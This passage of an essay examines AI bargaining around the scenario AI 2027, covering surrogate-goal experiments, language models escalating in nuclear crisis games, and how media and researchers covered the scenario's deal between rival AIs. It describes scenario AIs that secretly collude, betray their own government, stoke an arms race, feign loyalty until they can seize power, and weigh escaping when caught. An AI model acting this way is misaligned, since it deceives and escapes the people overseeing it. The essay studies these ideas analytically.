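- A variation on the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The fresh conversation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. The threatener would then have a reason to go back to threatening something that does matter.

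The researchers also checked whether the models had become averse to money being burned in general, using 1,216 situations without threats in which the model could prevent the burning.

| Method | Gave the same response to both kinds of threat? | Average change in situations without threats |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much less reliably than the others | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
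| Fine-tuning | Most reliably | About 9% |
| Three steps | Almost as reliably as fine-tuning | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall, and the version with fine-tuned rewriting also gave more consistent responses than the simple prompt. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but it didn't have this effect on GPT-4. Under the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many of the threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

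In early trials, some of these models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers had to adjust the instructions before they could test surrogate goals.

The results of Oesterheld and colleagues are encouraging for the first half of the idea, getting an AI to respond as its owner wants. But the experiment didn't test the second half, because no opponent had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or switch to the harmless threat. Each model could also only give in or refuse. A real target might hire guards or call the police, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response would be to a threat to burn money.

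### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a dispute, over 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

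At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position.

Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which included threats and displays of force, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. In the 70% game, if A gave in 25% of the time and otherwise fought, B would expect 25 from demanding 70, half of what it could get from an even split. Joining a commitment race helps only if the other side is enough of a "coward", in Kokotajlo's word, to give in. The models kept making threats even though their opponents mostly didn't give in.

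A reputation for keeping one's word didn't prevent escalation either. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly believable, yet their game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was reliable and restrained, but its opponents took advantage and it won none of them. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won 75%. The games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

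Payne suggests that training may make it hard for the models to give in, or that they expect any concession to ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that under the rules every game ended with a winner, so the models had little reason to look for a compromise. Two AIs dividing space, by contrast, can both do well.

Results depend heavily on the format of the test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on single decisions instead of a long contest. In 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model. These figures are much less alarming than Payne's, but the two aren't directly comparable because a long game offers many chances to escalate.

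The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in a different order each time, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. This inconsistency makes it hard to attribute a bargaining strategy to a model. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

*Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and specially built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive offers, even though the other players often rejected them. A player loses very little when a trade is rejected, so it makes sense to ask for a lot and risk a refusal. Two AIs that would go to war after a refusal should be more careful, because they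 have much more to lose.

None of these experiments gives a useful estimate of whether Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 would reach a deal. The models tested are far from superintelligent, and several are old. None could prove to its opponent that it had bound itself to a demand, which is the ability that matters most in a commitment race. A superintelligence might bargain much better than these models, or it might make the same kinds of mistakes with much more powerful commitments.

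The results could matter more if a superintelligence inherits commitments from people or weaker AIs, because someone who understood bargaining poorly might then decide what it could later accept. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that the models it had tried were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of explanation. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) has since described how to test whether models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements. Newer models may do better, but Agent-4 designs Agent-5 within months of being built, which would leave little time to check.

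## Did the scenarios bring AI bargaining into public discussion?

*AI 2027* reached a very large audience. Its authors hoped to "spark a broad conversation" about where AI is heading, and most of the public discussion was about how soon superintelligence might arrive and whether America would beat China to it. The deals between the AIs got sustained attention mainly on a few specialist forums, where some participants had been thinking about such deals for years. There is less evidence about the scenario's influence on researchers, but most of the ideas they worked on in 2026 are older than it.

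### How many people read it?

A few weeks after publication, the *AI 2027* team reported that almost a million people had visited the website and that 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo also went on Hard Fork, the *New York Times* technology podcast, and on Glenn Beck's show. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists.

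Claims about how many people read *AI 2027* have grown over time. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo in September 2025 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that over a million people read the scenario in the first few weeks. By July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* described it as "read by millions". This could be true, since the website had been up for another year by then, but visiting a page isn't the same as reading it. The scenario is 71 pages long, and none of these figures shows how many people reached either ending, where the deals are.

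The best-known reader is the American Vice President, JD Vance. He has treated a pause in AI development as at least conceivable, but has worried that it might harm America in a race with China. People who follow AI policy disagreed about whether his response was a success for the scenario. His comments concern a deal between governments, and he could have had the same worry without noticing that the AIs in the scenario make their own deal.

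Far more people came across the story on YouTube. *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025) retold it in July 2025 for AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours. The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reported 8.9 million by December, and *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reported more than 10 million by March. A BBC World Service video about *AI 2027* was also unusually successful, so the story seems to attract viewers regardless of who presents it.

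### What did YouTube viewers learn about the deals?

Floyd covers the deals in both endings about two-thirds of the way through a roughly 35-minute video. On average, people watched only 29% of it, or about ten minutes.

The average limits how many viewers could have heard about the deals. Reaching them meant watching at least two-thirds of the video, so even if everyone else left immediately, at most about 44% of views got that far. The true figure is probably much lower. If the viewers who reached the deals stayed to the end and the rest watched a tenth of the video on average, about 21% of views reached the deals, or 1.9 million of the 8.9 million.

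Most viewers left the video before the AIs started bargaining. Those who stayed would still be about twice as many as the website's visitors in its first weeks, so more people may have learned about the bargaining from the video than from the original.

The video differs from *AI 2027* in both endings. According to Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, a transcript of the video, Floyd says that Agent-5 and the Chinese AI both realise an arms race would help them, stoke it, and then arrange the peace treaty. *AI 2027* leaves open whether they planned the arms race together. Floyd also says that the Chinese AI's best move is to coordinate with the most powerful entity in the world. That is a reasonable guess at its motive, and clearer than anything in the original.

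Floyd's account of the slowdown ending leaves out most of what makes the deal interesting. In his video, the American government knows about the talks, the two AIs design a new one to enforce the peace, and the arms race actually ends. The video doesn't mention the division of space, or that China's AI has betrayed its own government. Someone who knew only this version would think the treaty was the whole deal, but in the original scenario the treaty is a decoy.

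Floyd ends with three lessons, none of them about AIs cooperating with each other: very capable AI could arrive soon, the world won't be ready by default, and the results will affect jobs, geopolitics and who holds power.

The video had 35,000 comments by December 2025. Messinger's summary of the complaints lists the US–China framing, speculation, alarmism, and too much faith in what language models can do. At least one commenter surely mentioned Consensus-1, but it wasn't a common enough topic to make the list.

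### What did critics and interviewers ask about?

The team's own roundup of reactions from April 2025 covers about a dozen critics, but none of the criticisms in it is about the deals between the AIs. The critics asked whether China would really fall behind, whether one slow step would hold up the rest of AI research, and whether tariffs would delay everything by making data centres 15–17% more expensive. The AI researcher Max Harms alone had eight qualms.

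The writer and poker player Maria Konnikova came closest to discussing AI bargaining publicly. In a conversation with Nate Silver about whether AIs could manipulate people, she said that manipulation is easy to resist in poker because everyone at the table is an opponent, but harder to resist in real life because people have to stay open to mutually beneficial alliances. Konnikova was talking about humans, but DeepCent-2 has the same difficulty with Agent-5.

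A *New York Times* interview came close to raising the subject of AI bargaining. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) described two AIs, one American and one Chinese, whose governments believe they are loyal although one or both have drifted towards other goals. He asked Kokotajlo what happens next. Kokotajlo talked about the committee's decision at OpenBrain, the arms race, and AIs waiting until they have enough hard power to stop pretending. Neither man mentioned the possibility that the two AIs might talk to each other.

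Later in the interview, Douthat said that in the slowdown ending, the American and Chinese AIs both stay aligned with the people running them. This is wrong about the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, and the deal in that ending depends on its disloyalty. Kokotajlo didn't correct him and went on to discuss how governments might treat citizens whose work they no longer need.

Kokotajlo may have left out the race deal because his time was limited and human extinction is easier to follow with one AI than with two. The short summary on the *AI 2027* website leaves it out as well. A journalist who relied on the summary and the interview would not learn that the American and Chinese AIs work together.

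The September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours was longer. It opened with the audio of Floyd's video, so listeners heard about the deals between AIs before the conversation began. Kokotajlo and Rodriguez then talked for about an hour and a half, and the deals they repeatedly discussed were between America and China. Kokotajlo said that in most of his team's war games, leaders badly want an agreement, but each side fears that the other will hide a data centre and keep going. He called for more work on devices that could check what a chip is doing.

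Near the end, Kokotajlo did discuss AIs bargaining for humans and with them. He would like everyone to have an AI representative that negotiates on their behalf. He also thinks that if a misaligned AI admits what it wants and cooperates, people should cooperate in return. For example, they could give some high scores to an AI that only cares about getting high scores in training.

Public discussion of deals had increased by 2026, largely because the team had published *AI 2040*, its plan for a slowdown. Much of Kokotajlo's second interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in July, was about how America and China could make each other keep an agreement. In one proposal, America would build new data centres in Mongolia and China would build them in Canada, so that either country could destroy the other's data centres without bloodshed if the agreement broke down. None of the interview's chapter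 headings refers to AIs bargaining with each other.

Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Patel's summary covers their forecasts, the case for not antagonising China if the world will need a treaty, and how well future AIs would treat people, but not how those AIs would treat each other.

| Source | Date | Does it mention a deal between the AIs? |
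|---|---|---|
| The *AI 2027* team's roundup of criticism | April 2025 | No |
| Douthat | May 2025 | No |
| Floyd | July 2025 | Yes, in both endings |
| 80,000 Hours | September 2025 | Only in the video played at the start |
| Messinger's list of complaints | December 2025 | No |
| 80,000 Hours | July 2026 | Not in the summary or chapter headings |
| Patel | November 2026 | Not in the host's summary |

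Seven items, only one of them from a newspaper, can't show how often the press as a whole mentioned the deals. But several are long conversations with the lead author, where the deals were more likely to come up than in a short news story.

### What did Chinese readers see?

China's AI betrays China in both endings of *AI 2027*, which should interest Chinese readers, but very few of the first Chinese reports mentioned it. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) examines nine articles, videos and discussions, most from the first few days after publication.

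The most prominent article appeared within a day on the messaging platform WeChat, and then on Sina Finance and The Paper, two widely read mainstream sites. Its timeline leaves out everything to do with China. In the last entry, Agent-5 is consolidating its power, with no sign of a rival. Someone also posted the first 46 minutes of Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, with Chinese subtitles. The excerpt ends before the sections on the race with China and on misalignment.

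People were franker on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the scenario had more than 155,000 views. They argued about the race, export controls on chips and how hard alignment would be, and many complained that the story was biased against China. The description of the thread doesn't mention the AIs' deal.

Two of the nine mentioned AI bargaining, both of them small blog posts. Liu Wei described Chinese AI betraying its creators through secret negotiations with American AIs. The other author labelled the scenario science fiction and wrote that a small American committee makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence. That post had 24 views two weeks later. A video walkthrough with 105 views may be a third case. It covered the slowdown ending but left out the protests against the Chinese government.

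*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* suggests that most of the cutting was self-censorship. The *AI 2027* website was still accessible in China without special software, so the state apparently hadn't blocked it. A cautious editor would have an obvious reason to remove a story in which an AI betrays the Communist Party. But American interviewers, who had no such reason, mostly left the deal out too. Some of the Chinese writers may also have thought it a minor detail, so it's unclear from the omissions which writers were censoring themselves.

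### Who did discuss the deals?

The detailed discussion took place on forums and blogs, in pieces such as Finnveden and Davidson's exchange of July 2025 and Gatlen's critique of the race deal. Both are serious attempts to test the bargaining, and both go much further than any of the interviews.

Bargaining between rival AIs seems to have interested fewer readers of the AI Futures Project's blog than AI timelines did. In early 2026, Veld's scenario about rival AIs had 68 likes, while an update to the group's timelines model, published less than two weeks earlier, had 170. The scenario had nearly as many comments as the update, 43 compared with 49, so the readers it did interest seem to have had more to say.

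Some of them, like Dai, had also been interested in the subject long before *AI 2027*. Dai did comment on the scenario in 2025, but on a different topic, asking why Agent-4 doesn't fight back when OpenBrain catches it. Kokotajlo thought this was a good objection. He replied that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at corporate politics, and that trying to escape would have been very risky.

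In Veld's scenario, published nine months after *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does resist, and it needs allies because it can't win alone. This is the best example I know of *AI 2027* leading people to think harder about deals between AIs, and it came from an objection to a different part of the plot.

### Did researchers take up bargaining because of it?

Most of the ideas were available before April 2025:

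- **1995 and 2006:** Fearon's and Powell's explanations for war.
- **2008:** Dai's message about AIs merging.
- **2016 and 2017:** Oesterheld's and Baumann's work on surrogate goals.
- **2019:** Kokotajlo's post on commitment races.
- **November 2024:** An early prototype of flexHEG, the tamper-resistant chip system.

Consensus-1 resembles a proposal that was already 17 years old. *AI 2027* names flexHEGs as the kind of device its AIs envision, so in that case at least, the researchers influenced the story.

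There is some evidence of a revival in 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, DiGiovanni's model, Forethought's case for early agreements, the surrogate goals experiment, and Mohseni's and Thompson's models all came out that year. But only a comparable count for earlier years could show whether this was more than usual, and an increase wouldn't show that *AI 2027* had caused it.

The topics of this research suggest that it had other causes. The Center on Long-Term Risk mostly studies threats and AIs that commit to incompatible demands, and *AI 2027* contains almost nothing about either. If the scenario had shaped this research, I would expect more papers on the questions it leaves open, such as how a weaker AI could check a successor that a stronger one helped to design. DiGiovanni's example of a jointly trained successor resembles Consensus-1, but it resembles Dai's proposal just as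 closely.

The surrogate goals experiment probably began before the scenario came out in April 2025. It used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were all at least a year old by then, and researchers who started later would have had little reason to choose them.

AI progress is another possible cause of this research. Language models can now play bargaining games, so researchers can run experiments that were impossible a few years ago. Companies also use large groups of AI agents, so it is more urgent to know how these agents treat each other. Both developments would have encouraged the research even if nobody had written *AI 2027*.

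*AI 2027* clearly influenced the work that responds to it directly. Veld's scenario, for example, reuses its companies and AIs. The *AI 2027* team also planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. These responses are forecasts and critiques, though, and they don't show that *AI 2027* changed what bargaining theorists work on.

Counting the 2026 papers that cite *AI 2027* could overstate or understate its influence. An economist who had already decided to write about bargaining might cite the scenario in an opening paragraph to show that superintelligence could come soon. Another might become interested in bargaining after watching Floyd's video but cite only Fearon, for his model. Any influence on conversations and funding decisions would be even harder to trace.

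Asking the researchers what prompted them would help, although people don't always remember where they got an idea. Finding out how the scenario affected everyone else would be harder. Messinger wrote in January 2026 that the video team had not yet worked out how to measure its impact.
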